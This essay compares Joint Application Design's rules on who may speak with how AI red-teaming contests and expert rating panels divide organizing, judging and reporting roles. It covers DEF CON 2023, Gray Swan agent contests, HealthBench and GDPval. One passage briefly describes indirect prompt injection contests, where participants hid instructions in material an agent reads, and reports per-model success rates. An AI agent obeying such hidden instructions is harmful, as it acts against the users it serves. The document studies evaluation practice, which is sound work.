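# Separating facilitator, recorder and silent observers in human panels that evaluate AI: what Joint Application Design can and cannot offer

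## The JAD workshop and its rules on who may speak

Engineers at IBM developed Joint Application Design (JAD) in the 1970s as a workshop method for specifying computer systems. The future users of a system meet for several days under a trained leader and work out what the system should do, down to the layout of its screens. Three of its rules concern who may speak. The leader, whom most practitioners now call the facilitator, runs the discussion but does not contribute to its content. The recorder writes down what the group decides and does not contribute either. Developers who come to watch must stay silent.

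These rules have some interest outside software design because companies and public bodies now gather people to test and rate artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and whoever sets up such a panel can influence what it finds. One possible remedy is role separation, which means having different people run, record, watch and judge a session. JAD's inventors designed it for a rather different problem, which partly determines how much role separation can be expected to help AI panels.

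### Interviews one at a time

Before JAD, a systems analyst (the specialist who turns a business's needs into a technical design) usually learned those needs by interviewing future users separately. In their JAD manual, quoted in ArgonDigital's *JAD Sessions Part 1 The Need*, Jane Wood and Denise Silver complained of project leaders who went through one separate meeting after another. Interviews took a lot of time, and the analyst could easily misread the answers, according to the systems analysis textbook at W3Computing. Separate interviews also gave users no chance to settle disagreements among themselves. *Participatory Design versus Joint Application Design* (Carmel, Whitaker and George, 1992) puts this style of work at the bottom of a scale of user involvement, where the technical staff make the decisions and users only supply information.

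Gary Rush was a consultant who ran and taught such workshops. His trade press article, *A FAST Way to Define System Requirements* (Rush, 1985), reports that users and technical staff barely shared a language and fought over power, often without meaning to. Users demanded systems faster than the technical department could deliver them, or the department used its expertise as a kind of blackmail. Misunderstanding was expensive. Rush cited studies at IBM and three other organizations in which removing errors made up as much as 40% of a system's cost, and between 45% and 65% of the errors dated from the design stage.

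### Lind, Morris and Crawford

Sources disagree about who at IBM created JAD. By one account, Arnie Lind, a senior systems engineer at IBM Canada in Regina, Saskatchewan, created and named it in 1974. Developers were then spending months learning other people's jobs, and Lind proposed that the people who did those jobs design the application themselves. In the pilot project, nurses, administrators and a few developers spent a week designing a system for a hospital emergency room. Programmers then built it in under a month, when such work took 18 months on average. Lind later trained Chuck Morris and Tony Crawford, the two IBM employees whom most other writers credit with JAD.

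The dates for Morris and Crawford also vary, even within one writer's work. In a 1985 article, Rush wrote that IBM developed JAD in 1977. Rush (1999), in *JAD*, gave a range of 1977 through 1980. Rush (2006), in *JAD*, wrote that Morris conceived it in 1978 in IBM's Milwaukee office to help install a manufacturing planning system that IBM was selling, and that Crawford helped formalize it from 1979. Rush learned the method from Morris in person over two days in 1983, so Rush is a good source for Morris's version but not for what happened in Saskatchewan nine years earlier.

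Morris's version is the relevant one for the rules on speaking. Rush recalls that Morris took many of the roles from *How to Make Meetings Work*, a 1976 book by Michael Doyle and David Straus. If JAD did exist in 1974, any roles it had then cannot have come from that book.

Straus, an architect by training, founded a consultancy on meetings in 1969. According to Interaction Associates' *What is The Interaction Method™?*, he thought problem-solving meetings failed mostly because people did not separate process (how the group works) from content (what it is working on). The remedy was to split a meeting into four functions and give them to different people. Participants take part, a leader decides, a recorder looks after the information, and a facilitator manages the process, so the leader no longer runs the meeting.

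Doyle and Straus's facilitator is a neutral guide to process. Straus later described the facilitator's duties in a chapter available from O'Reilly as *Designate a Process Facilitator*. They include drawing up an agenda, choosing how to approach the problem, making sure everyone gets a chance to speak and handling conflicts. The recorder writes everyone's ideas in marker pen on large sheets of paper on the wall, which Doyle and Straus called the "group memory". Straus explained in *How to Make Collaboration Work* that people can stop repeating an idea to each other once it is on the paper.

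### From the scope to the signed document

A project in the original IBM style began with a planning workshop, where a group with more managers than clerks agreed on what the later sessions would design. The session leader then prepared for those sessions, doing much of an analyst's work in the process, and wrote a short statement of the workshop's purpose, scope, objectives and constraints. The sponsor, the executive paying for the project, agreed to this statement, and the participants could read it before they met. Rottmann's *Joint Application Development (JAD)* describes a version in which the sponsor also addresses everyone at a kickoff meeting and expresses support for the project and the facilitator.

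The design workshop typically ran for three days. The leader took the group through eight stages in the life of a piece of work, from planning and receiving it to sending it out and evaluating it, and showed the agenda and many of the questions on 35mm slides. At each stage the leader asked much the same questions: what people did, what information they needed, what should happen to that information and how they wanted to see it. If the stage was receiving a customer's order, for example, the clerks who handled orders would describe the job, then sketch the screen they wanted on an overhead projector with water-soluble markers. Magnetic vinyl shapes stood for data, printers and networks. Many participants had never seen a computer screen, so the leader also showed slides of sample screens.

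When the group could not settle an issue, the leader recorded it and the group assigned someone to resolve it. The recorder's notes became the specification. In Rottmann's outline, the team completes the design documents, signs them off and presents them to the sponsor, sometimes with a prototype. The sponsor then decides whether development goes ahead.

### Five roles and three rules

The sponsor sets the project's purpose and direction and usually stays away from most of the session, but still has authority. In Rottmann's version, the sponsor resolves conflicts over business policy and breaks ties.

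The facilitator leads the workshop. In the IBM version that Carmel and colleagues summarized, the facilitator belongs to neither the technical team nor the user group, is responsible for the agenda, discussion and documentation, and interrupts speakers when necessary. The recorder, whom IBM called the scribe, captures the charts, lists and definitions. Carmel and colleagues call this record the group memory, a phrase from Doyle and Straus.

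Participants supply the content. Rush remembers eight to ten in each workshop, from clerks up to managers. Carmel and colleagues report a rule of thumb to pick the people the business could least spare, but they often found workshops full of middle managers who could not specify the details of daily work. Observers are generally members of the development team who attend to learn what users need.

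The clearest statement of the three rules comes from Yatco (1999), in *Joint Application Design/Development*:

- The facilitator "serves the participants and does not contribute information to the meeting."
- The recorder writes up and publishes the proceedings, and likewise "does not contribute information to the meeting."
- Observers "are to sit behind the participants and are to silently observe the proceedings."

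Yatco, a student at the University of Missouri–St. Louis, compiled the list from practitioners' write-ups, so the wording may not be IBM's own. The list requires junior developers to keep quiet, but it puts the leader of the development team under a separate heading and allows the leader to contribute as long as this does not inhibit the participants.

Carmel and colleagues explain that technical people stay silent because they might intimidate the users or shoot down good ideas. Both dangers follow from the quarrels that Rush described. For example, a clerk who has never used a computer proposes something, a programmer says it is impossible, and the clerk stops proposing things. Rush thought an impartial leader could help, and cited a 1984 Antwerp study by DeBrabander and Thiers in which the bad effect of unequal power disappeared when a third party encouraged users to disregard the inequality.

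The other separations have more mundane reasons. Rottmann wanted a facilitator with no stake in the outcome, and warned that one from the technology supplier would spoil the team spirit. Both Rottmann and TechTarget's *joint application development (JAD)* argue that one person acting as both facilitator and recorder would slow the session down, but neither suggests that this person might slant the record.

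### A dozen offices, a dozen definitions

There was no single IBM rulebook for JAD that everybody followed. Rush recalls that a visitor to a dozen IBM offices would have come away with "a dozen different definitions of JAD", if anyone there had heard of it. Carmel and colleagues also found no single structure or definition. Of the two manuals in O'Reilly's *Further Reading*, Judy August's (1991) covers the way IBM did it, while Wood and Silver's (1995) covers the many variations. The versions also differ on who may speak.

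| Version | Facilitator | Recorder | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmel and colleagues, on IBM's traditional approach | Neutral, from neither side | Captures charts, lists and definitions | Stay away, or at most watch in silence |
| Rush, on the original workshops | Not completely neutral after doing an analyst's preparation | One or two people document the results | Programmers and analysts take part |
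| Rush, on JAD and its rivals in 1985 | Impartial, at times a referee | One or two people capture the documentation | The project leader and one or two advisers answer questions on feasibility and cost |
| W3Computing | Skilled communicator who reports to nobody in the group | Comes from the technical department | An analyst mostly listens but warns about excessive costs; observers offer technical explanations and advice |
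| Rottmann | Impartial, but knows information systems | May halt the session to clarify or rephrase | Representatives give advice; observers talk to others only in breaks or before and after sessions |
| TechTarget | Impartial, but from the supplier's organization | May ask for clarification | Representatives give advice; observers talk to others only in breaks or before and after sessions |

Nearly all of these accounts keep some form of neutral facilitator, although TechTarget's works for the supplier, which Rottmann warned against. Far fewer require all technical staff to stay silent. In the W3Computing textbook, even those called observers are there to give advice. Rottmann and TechTarget keep the silent observers but let other technical people at the table speak. Of these writers, only Yatco mentions where observers sit.

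Accounts of how JAD began also conflict. Carmel and colleagues present developers' silence or absence as IBM's traditional approach, and their participation as a later development. Rush, whom Morris trained, remembers programmers and analysts among the participants from the start. Both may be right about different offices. Rush's list of what the JAD-like methods had in common includes a neutral facilitator, a documenter, a sponsor, and participants from both the business and the project team, but no silent observer. The third rule looks like a practice that some JAD leaders adopted rather than part of the method's core.

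### Good specifications, quickly

Carmel and colleagues say JAD was meant to speed up design and produce comprehensive, high-quality results. Lockwood (1989), in *Using Facilitated Team Techniques to Define Information System Requirements*, similarly says the whole family of methods aims to get high-quality specifications from users in less time.

Advocates measured JAD's success by time, cost, completeness and user satisfaction. At CNA Insurance in 1983, a project without JAD took eight hours of requirements and design work per function point (a standard unit of software size), while one with JAD took 2.5. Rush reported this in 1985 as a productivity gain of more than 200%. In 2006 Rush put the gain from JAD at CNA at more than 25%, though that figure may cover more of the work. Capers Jones studied over 60 software projects and found that those without JAD missed up to 35% of the functions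 they needed, compared with 5 to 10% for those with it. Carmel and colleagues collected many such figures but were wary of them, because they could not check the methods behind most of the findings and some looked like estimates that enthusiasts had made afterwards. None of the figures compares sessions in which developers kept silent with sessions in which they spoke, so they are not evidence about the third rule.

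A deeper difficulty with borrowing the rules is that JAD was not a safeguard against bias in evaluation. The system usually did not exist yet, so there was nothing to evaluate, although some organizations came closer by using JAD to choose between software packages or to review successive versions of a prototype. The developers also had good reason to want accurate answers, because they would have to fix any mistakes in the specification. Keeping them silent stopped their manner from getting in the way of those answers. JAD's record offers almost no evidence on whether silence would also restrain people who hope for a particular verdict.

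JAD's promoters also wanted participants to commit to the result. The W3Computing textbook lists users' identification with the new system among the reasons to use JAD, and Rottmann's first rule for participants is to gain consensus. These goals make sense when participants will have to use the system, but they would be odd for evaluators whose job is to find its faults.

That job takes two main forms in AI. In *red-teaming*, people deliberately try to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults. In a *rating panel*, people score or compare an AI system's answers, usually each alone at a screen. In both, the organizer is the company, institute or agency that sets up and runs the panel, and the panelists are the people who produce its attacks, ratings or judgements.

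*Steering* is any influence by the organizer or sponsor, intended or not, that moves a panel's findings away from what the panelists would otherwise have reported. The programmer whose remark silences the clerk is steering, even if the remark was honest and technically correct. A facilitator who cuts a quarrel short is steering only if this changes what the group reports.

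## Who fills these roles when people test or rate an AI system

Few AI panels have anyone called a facilitator or a recorder, so they have to be compared with JAD by task rather than by title. Someone has to recruit the panelists, brief them, answer their questions, watch them (or decide not to), judge what they submit and write the report. JAD has rules for most of these tasks but none for judging. Its participants agree on a specification among themselves, and the sponsor then accepts or rejects it.

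Organizers of AI panels divide the work in very different ways. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews some exercises in which people only wrote prompts, some that had separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting, and some that combined these roles. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic project in which several hundred crowdworkers both attacked a chatbot and assessed its answers for harm.

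### DEF CON, 2023

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, which hosts AI events at the convention, ran it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the contestants tested large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI built the platform they used.

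The 2,244 contestants were volunteers, and recruitment was more or less open to anyone. Gillespie and colleagues mention field experts, security consultants, doctoral students and some industry red-teamers, as well as novices and even children, for whom the organizers had removed technical hurdles. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. The tasks ranged from cybersecurity to misinformation and human rights, so the organizers had decided which kinds of failure people would look for before the contest began.

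The White House science office and several technology companies sponsored the event. Leading AI companies provided their models, according to *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for that office. The organizers described the exercise as a way to put the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into practice. JAD fits rather well here, since a JAD sponsor also agrees to the purpose and scope before the participants meet.

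The companies involved in the DEFCON31 red team challenge fit JAD's role of silent observer less well, because they had a say in both the design and the write-up. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the executive summary of Humane Intelligence's report, whose five authors came from Humane Intelligence and two companies that had supplied models, Cohere and Google. Before publication, the authors also sent the report to all their "design partners", a group that included companies.

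The report describes its analysis as independent. This is partly credible, because the chatbots' answers were not labeled with a vendor's name and the report dealt with language models as a class, so a Google employee could not easily have favored Google's model. The missing labels are less reassuring about findings on language models in general, where Google and Cohere had the same interest. The executive summary also doesn't state who decided whether an attack had succeeded, the judgment that most directly determines the numbers.

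Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus received the data from the challenge, and Humane Intelligence later put the conversations online. Outsiders could therefore, in principle, check the analysis.

### Gray Swan's agent challenge, spring 2025

Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosts red-teaming contests on its website. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The targets were agents, AI systems that can use tools such as a customer database as well as talk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and UK AISI researchers, reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

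Anyone could register for the contest, and participants received a written briefing. The researchers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, a harmful result to produce and criteria for success, and released them in four weekly waves. The contest's public page, Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, also directed participants to a document explaining the judging criteria. The models had code names such as Polaris and Vega, and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification.

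Software instantly judged each submission, and a participant who disagreed could appeal to human judges at UK AISI, which had also helped calibrate the software. On April 2, when the last wave was already under way, Gray Swan (2025) announced the US AI Safety Institute as a second judge. But Gray Swan later reported that UK AISI handled all the appeals.

UK AISI was also the main sponsor, so the same body paid for the contest, helped set its standard of success, ruled on disputes and co-wrote the paper. A JAD practitioner might not have objected to one body having this much power, because the sponsor also breaks ties in Rottmann's version of JAD. UK AISI had no model in the contest and no obvious reason to prefer one company's model to another's, though it may have had some interest in a dramatic result because its work is finding such weaknesses.

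The other sponsors did have models in the contest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contributed to the prizes, and Gray Swan's *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* appeared while the contest was running. The prizes mostly went to people who broke models, so the money did not clearly favor the companies that gave it.

Gray Swan does not fit JAD's standards for a facilitator well, because its business includes helping AI labs secure their models, although it assured participants that it would not train its own defenses on their attacks. It also helped write the scenarios, which seems much like adding content.

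A participant in Gray Swan's contest who noticed a fault quite different from those in the scenarios had no scenario to submit it under. If the scenarios also fix what can count as a fault, I would not put much weight on the argument that they were only an agenda, which JAD facilitators draw up as well, and that the attacks were the content. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets, argues that choices of prompts, categories and metrics partly create what counts as harm.

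### Developers help write the test, late 2025

The companies had a larger role in Gray Swan's next large contest, in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta all had models in the contest and helped design its 41 scenarios. Labs also sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

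Some of this help is hard to do without, because the organizers wanted realistic scenarios and the people who build agents know what those agents do in practice. But a developer may also know which scenarios its own model handles well, and could use that knowledge without meaning to.

The results leave that worry unresolved. Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), and Dziemian and colleagues name Anthropic, but not Google, among the designers. But Anthropic's models also held up best in the spring contest, whose paper had no authors from the labs, so the simplest explanation is that they were harder to break.

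Automated judges decided whether each submission succeeded. For most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 against written criteria. An attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organizers took that threshold from earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

UK AISI was again a sponsor and helped with the scenarios. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis methods, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Both government bodies received the full data, while each lab received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones.

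This has become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a related public contest in which the Beam model is a target and Reflection, the company behind it, is a co-sponsor.

### OpenAI's expert panels

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer health questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company worked with 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria for judging the replies, nearly ten per conversation. A criterion might describe something a good reply should include or avoid. National Law Review's *HealthBench* adds that physicians helped decide what to evaluate, wrote the criteria and checked the automatic grading against human judgement.

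The physicians wrote the standard, but in routine use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, applies it by marking which criteria each reply meets. To check the model's grading, physicians graded a large sample of replies themselves, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counts 60,896 of their grades. In JAD terms, the participants wrote the specification and the developer's software inspects the product, which the same developer may well have built.

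*MeditronFO* (2026) offers a small test of whether a developer's model favors that developer when used as a grader. OpenAI had published HealthBench scores for its model gpt-oss-120b, with its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. With Google's Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead, gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full test and 6.4 points lower on a set of criteria that several physicians had agreed on. Changing the grader moved the scores by several points but showed no consistent favor to OpenAI, though one comparison can't settle the question.

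OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an ordinary rating panel. It compares AI systems with professionals on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a document or a spreadsheet. OpenAI required its experts to have at least four years' experience and to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. These experts wrote the tasks, and OpenAI brought in additional professionals to grade the results.

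A grader received a request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work, and wrote down the reasons for the ranking. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. OpenAI's staff did most of the other work, including choosing the occupations, running the models, analyzing the rankings and writing the paper.

Running the models involved decisions that no grader saw. The staff took Claude's work from its ordinary user interface so it could use a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code. They still reported that a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, did best. This is some evidence that an organizer with nearly every role can still publish an unwelcome result, but it doesn't show whether the margin would have been the same if someone else had run the test.

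OpenAI has continued to use experts this way. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reviews a later OpenAI benchmark built on clinicians' real chats. It reports that at least three physicians ruled on every example across three phases of review. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes work with more than 80 licensed mental health experts.

### Working alone

JAD's rules on who may speak address problems that arise in group conversation. A GDPval grader comparing two spreadsheets has no programmer in the room and no colleagues to talk over, so there is little reason for a rule that keeps developers silent. DEF CON was a live event, but each contestant mainly talked to a chatbot rather than to other people.

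Organizers still have to do the facilitator's work, but they do most of it in writing. They set the question in the instructions, use practice items and quizzes to show panelists what they regard as a good answer, and use quality checks to decide whose answers count. In Gray Swan's spring contest, instant verdicts from software also provided some of this guidance. Participants whose attacks failed could revise them until the software accepted them, so the final submissions depended partly on the software's criteria for success.

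If a JAD facilitator steers a workshop by misdescribing a question, the error affects only that workshop, and someone there may object. A badly written instruction can bias every rater in the same direction, so adding more raters doesn't correct the error. Raters who never meet also can't discover that the same sentence puzzled them all.

A large advantage of written instructions is that the organizer can publish them, whereas spoken help tends to go unrecorded. Feffer and colleagues point out that staff at in-person exercises may have clarified things for participants in ways the final reports left out. I expect this happens a fair amount at an event like DEF CON, where novices work under a time limit.

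Raters who work alone also don't need to agree with each other or share a record. In spring 2025, Gray Swan told participants to keep successful attacks private until 30 days after the contest. Secrecy makes sense in a competition, and it also keeps one person's success from leading everyone else to try the same approach, but it prevents participants from improving on each other's half-finished ideas.

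Expert raters often disagree. GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. In the HealthBench check on automatic grading, two to five physicians labeled each item, and *MeditronFO* puts the agreement between one physician's labels and the others' at 0.67, on a measure where 1 is perfect. A JAD facilitator would treat such a disagreement as unresolved and have the physicians discuss it. The HealthBench file instead contains their separate labels, which someone later combines by a rule. Discussion might clear up a misreading, but it might also let the most senior physician's view prevail.

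Software takes over much of the recorder's job, and in one respect does it better, since it can keep every message without deciding which ones matter. A complete log protects against careless recording, but much less against a slanted summary, because the messages are still selected and sorted later. In the late 2025 contest, Gray Swan counted 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates. Participants chose to submit 67,634 of them for judging, and the judges accepted 8,648. GDPval's graders wrote out their reasons in full, but OpenAI then used an automated process to sort those reasons into categories.

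### Judging someone else's product

People in a JAD workshop bear the consequences of a poor specification. A DEF CON contestant has no comparable reason to care whether the report is right, so organizers rely on prizes, fees and professional pride instead.

AI developers are also in a different position, because they usually have a model already and may want two different things from the panel. A company benefits from hearing about every fault in private, because it can then fix them, but it would rather have a good score when the results are public.

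Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest gave the sponsoring labs all the attack data and kept seven of the 22 models anonymous in the published results because labs had asked for this. The labs may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may simply not have wanted someone else's rankings to announce their products, since several of the models were unreleased at the time.

Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies often use their own employees as red-teamers, who may be unable to refuse the work and may have signed agreements that stop them from raising concerns in public. Strict JAD rules would make these employees silent observers, but in AI testing they are sometimes the whole panel.

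### Who held which role

None of these organizers ran the same panel both with the roles separated and with them combined, so these exercises did not test whether JAD's rules work for AI panels. Any case for using the rules there has to draw on other kinds of group. The exercises do suggest that a rule about who may speak during the session would have changed fairly little. Any influence that companies had over tests of their own models came mostly before the session, through money and the design of the tasks, or afterward, through the report and the choice of which models to name.

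In the table, "labs" means companies whose models were under test.

| Work | DEF CON, 2023 | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 | OpenAI's panels, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | White House science office, technology companies | UK AISI, labs | UK AISI, labs | OpenAI |
| Recruiting | The three organizers, from convention visitors | Gray Swan, by open registration | Gray Swan, by public contest | OpenAI |
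| Writing tasks or criteria | Organizers, with "design partners" that included companies | Gray Swan, UK AISI | Gray Swan, UK AISI, labs | Physicians (HealthBench); professionals (GDPval) |
| Briefing and answering questions | Organizers, through set tasks and perhaps in person | Written rules and instant software verdicts | Written scenarios and instant feedback | Training and a quiz (GDPval) |
| Watching or inspecting | Companies saw the report before publication | Sponsoring labs received all attack data | Labs received attacks on their own and open models; UK AISI and CAISI received everything | OpenAI, as organizer |
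| Judging | Not named in the executive summary | Software, then UK AISI on appeal | Software | GPT-4.1 (HealthBench); professionals (GDPval) |
| Recording | Scale AI's platform | Gray Swan's platform | Gray Swan's platform | OpenAI |
| Writing the report | Staff of Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google | Gray Swan, UK AISI | Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI, CAISI | OpenAI |
| Roles that one organization combined | Cohere and Google each supplied a model and co-wrote the report | UK AISI paid, helped write the tasks, judged appeals and co-wrote the report | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each supplied models, helped write the tasks and co-wrote the report | OpenAI did nearly everything except the experts' own writing and grading |

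## Four views on what keeps a panel free of steering

Whether JAD's rules would help an AI panel depends on where steering comes from, and there are at least four views on this. Professional facilitators focus on conduct in the room, researchers who study red-teaming instructions focus on what organizers decide before anyone arrives, and financial regulators focus on money. In the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, experts and users talk to each other as peers, which suggests that silencing the experts may be the wrong remedy.

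Only the red-teaming researchers wrote about AI panels. The others wrote about meetings, company accounts and workplace software, so their arguments must be extended somewhat to cover people who attack or rate a chatbot.

### Separate the roles

The case for role separation rests on deference. Pieced together from writing on JAD and on facilitation, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever runs a session decides who speaks, when a topic closes and what goes on the record.
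2. People tend to defer to someone with that much power, so that person's opinions carry more weight than they deserve.
3. It is possible to run a discussion without taking a position on its subject.
4. So people with power over the process should have no voice in the content.

Technical experts can intimidate people without running anything, which is why the strict version of JAD silences developers too.

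In 1985 Rush attributed the success of JAD's session leaders to their position as "objective outsiders". Viali, in *Front-end loading with facilitated joint application development techniques*, includes a neutral facilitator in the definition of JAD. UNC's meeting guide, *Facilitator, Recorder, and Timekeeper Roles*, adds that a leader who lets someone else run the meeting can concentrate on the substance.

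Neutrality is also a professional duty. In the International Association of Facilitators' *Statement of Values & Code of Ethics* (2004), members undertake to be impartial about content and to influence the outcome as little as they can. They disclose conflicts of interest and personal bias before accepting a job. If they know something the group needs and can't get elsewhere, they may offer it after explaining that they are changing roles. They also promise to get consent before reporting what individual participants said. On an AI panel this promise might matter as much as neutrality, because panelists could criticize a model without worrying that the facilitator would give their names to its developer.

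Writers on facilitation disagree about neutrality. In *Third Party Group Facilitation*, Jay reviews a literature in which Wong calls it a "cardinal tenet", while Kirk and Broussine dismiss as "fallacious" the idea that facilitators stand outside an organization's politics. Jay also quotes Schuman, who thought that whoever manages the process has an enormous influence on it and therefore on the outcome. *Neutrality*, a student thesis on dialogues about natural resources, describes a tension between facilitators' duties to stay neutral and to make sure that every party has a voice. Asking a quiet participant to speak is a decision about process, but it changes which opinions the group hears.

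Jay also interviewed 20 managers who had hired facilitators and 20 facilitators. The managers expected facilitation to produce the outcomes they wanted, and the facilitators largely accepted this. "We actually use facilitators to drive groups," one public-sector manager said. One consultant sided so openly with a chief executive that he said "we" had got rid of a board member. Jay found the interviewees through a facilitators' network, so they may not be typical. The interviews are also better evidence of what managers want than of whether groups comply.

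Facilitators have a fairly good reply to the general criticism. The International Association of Facilitators already accepts that anything a facilitator does may affect the process, so its members need to show only that a facilitator who stays out of the content steers the panel less than one who argues.

Jay's managers are a harder problem, because a facilitator can do nothing wrong in the room and still be working toward the sponsor's goal. The association's code counts both the group and the people who hire a facilitator as clients. If an AI developer hired the facilitator for a panel on its own model, the developer and the panel would both be clients, and they might want different findings.

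### Control the design

Feffer and colleagues argue that the range of risks a red-teaming exercise covers is largely something its designers decide rather than something the red-teamers discover. Applied to panels generally, the argument is:

1. Panelists mostly find the kinds of fault that their instructions direct them to look for.
2. The organizer writes those instructions, and usually decides what counts as a fault, before the panel starts.
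3. Good conduct during the session can't bring back a risk that the instructions left out.
4. So whoever sets the questions, scope and instructions has steered the panel before it meets.

They compare this to the framing effect, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people decide differently about the same problem when its wording changes. Red-teaming instructions differ by much more than wording. Some organizers simply tell people to make the AI behave badly, while others name one area of risk and divide it into categories. Two panels with such different instructions would be doing different jobs, even with the same facilitator. If a panel finds few harms in some area, the result depends partly on the model and partly on what the organizer asked for.

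Feffer and colleagues propose disclosure as the remedy. They say organizers should publish their instructions or, where the text might help attackers, at least describe its main features. This helps readers interpret the findings, but it leaves the organizer in charge of the questions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would also change who decides, by having outside auditors of AI companies choose their own measures and criteria for success and widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. They recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions and criteria before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the findings. Their auditors are organizations with access to a company's confidential information, and their job is much bigger than sitting on a rating panel, but the same rules could apply to whoever designs a panel.

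One difficulty with this view is that every panel needs some question. If any instruction counts as steering, no panel can be free of it, and it is unclear what the panelists would "otherwise" have reported. A narrow question isn't suspicious in itself. A panel on medical advice won't find security flaws, but this misleads nobody unless the report calls the model safe in general. The useful comparison is between the developer's instructions and those that someone with nothing to gain would have written for the same purpose.

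### Change the incentives

Companies that sell shares to the US public must have an independent auditor check their accounts, but they pay the auditor themselves. By the late 1990s the large accounting firms were also earning a growing share of their income from consulting, some of it for companies they audited. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, responded with tighter rules in 2000. The reasoning in the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* concerns auditors, but it carries over to panels:

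1. The more someone has at stake in a judgment, the more likely that stake is to affect it.
2. The influence can be so subtle that the person doesn't notice it, so good intentions are a weak defense.
3. Panelists whom a developer chooses, pays and may hire again have a stake in pleasing that developer.
4. So they will lean its way, however silent its staff are.

Opponents of the rules pointed out that auditors also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. The SEC accepted this but didn't think it was enough. A scandal damages the whole firm, whereas the income from a client goes largely to the partner and office that do the work. Opponents also argued that clients had always paid their auditors, so Congress must have been content with the conflict of interest. The SEC replied that Congress had tolerated a conflict it couldn't easily avoid, and that this didn't justify adding others.

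An anonymous rater has even less reputation to lose than a partner in an accounting firm. But a rater paid a single flat fee also gains little from leniency, and may not know who the client is. An expert who hopes to be invited to the next panel is in a position closer to the auditor's. Prizes for successful attacks, like Gray Swan's, discourage leniency.

The SEC (2021) first considers whether an arrangement gives the auditor a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, or has the auditor check its own work, act as the client's manager or employee, or advocate for the client. It also bans contingent fees, which depend on the result of the work, and generally requires lead partners to leave a client after five years. Much AI testing would fail these standards, including red-teaming of a company's model by its own employees.

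Brundage and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They say that an auditor's pay must not depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of getting more work or keeping access to new models. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on which works best.

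Their worry applies at least as much to organizers as to panelists. For instance, Gray Swan's security work for AI labs resembles the consulting that troubled the SEC.

### Keep the informed people talking

Participatory design developed in Scandinavia with support from governments, trade unions and universities. Its practitioners wanted democracy at work as much as better software. According to Carmel and colleagues, the same designer ran the workshop and gave technical advice, two jobs that JAD keeps separate, and tried to do both as a peer of the workers.

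Users and designers were supposed to learn from each other. Users learned about computers, and designers learned about the users' work, for instance by serving as clerks in a library that needed a new system. Users also tried prototypes, and when something went wrong, they discussed why with the designers. A red-teamer and a developer could similarly discuss a chatbot's bad answer to work out whether it was a rare accident, a known limitation or a mistake in the test.

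For AI panels, the argument would be:

1. Developers know things that panelists need, such as which tools an agent can use.
2. Silence removes this knowledge but not the developer's interest in the result, which can still act through the design, the pay and the report.
3. Panelists can challenge a bias that someone voices, but not one that stays hidden.
4. So informed people should speak, and the organizer should protect open disagreement.

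Participatory designers counted mutual learning and the resolution of conflicts among the signs of a successful project. They weren't discussing bias in evaluations, and their work didn't require the claim that people can challenge a bias once they hear it.

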